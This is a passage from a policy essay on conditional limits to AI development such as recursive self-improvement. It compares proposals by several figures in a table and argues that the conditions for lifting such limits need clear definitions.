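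An independent tester with a secret set of texts could fix the first problem but not the second, so perplexity would have to be one of several measures. Pachocki may agree, since Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) says the limits could rest "partly" on perplexity.

### The condition also needs a definition

Most of these proposals are conditional, like the coalition's call in September to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". This addresses much of the complaint about speculation, because supporters do not have to prove that the activity will always be dangerous. The limit ends if developers can make it safe.

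The complaint about definitions is harder to answer for a conditional ban than for a permanent one, because the drafters have to define what would end the ban as well as what it forbids.

| Proposal | What developers may not do | When the limit ends | What still needs a definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September coalition | Exceed a limit on recursive self-improvement | When it "can be done safely" | The activity, the limit and "safely" |
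| Brakel, citing the UN's human rights chief | Exceed a limit on its use | When the research to make it safe "has been done" | Which research, and who decides that it is finished |
| Pachocki | Cross a shared capability limit | When monitoring reaches a concrete milestone | The milestone and a common scale |
| Amodei | Use a much stronger new model to improve later ones | After perhaps 60 to 90 days | How much stronger a model has to be |

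Amodei's waiting period has the clearest ending, since anyone can count days, as Mary Warnock said of the 14-day limit on embryo research. But the 60 days will end whether or not anyone has learned that the model is safe. A developer might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significant" alone. The coalition's condition concerns safety directly, but without an agreed test, its limit could last as long as the whaling pause.

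Critics can fairly say that supporters of pacing have not solved this problem. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that "no one knows" what pacing means or how to put it into operation. He also expects governments to try it soon, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out the definitions and enforcement now. His complaint is a reason to draft and test definitions before governments need them.
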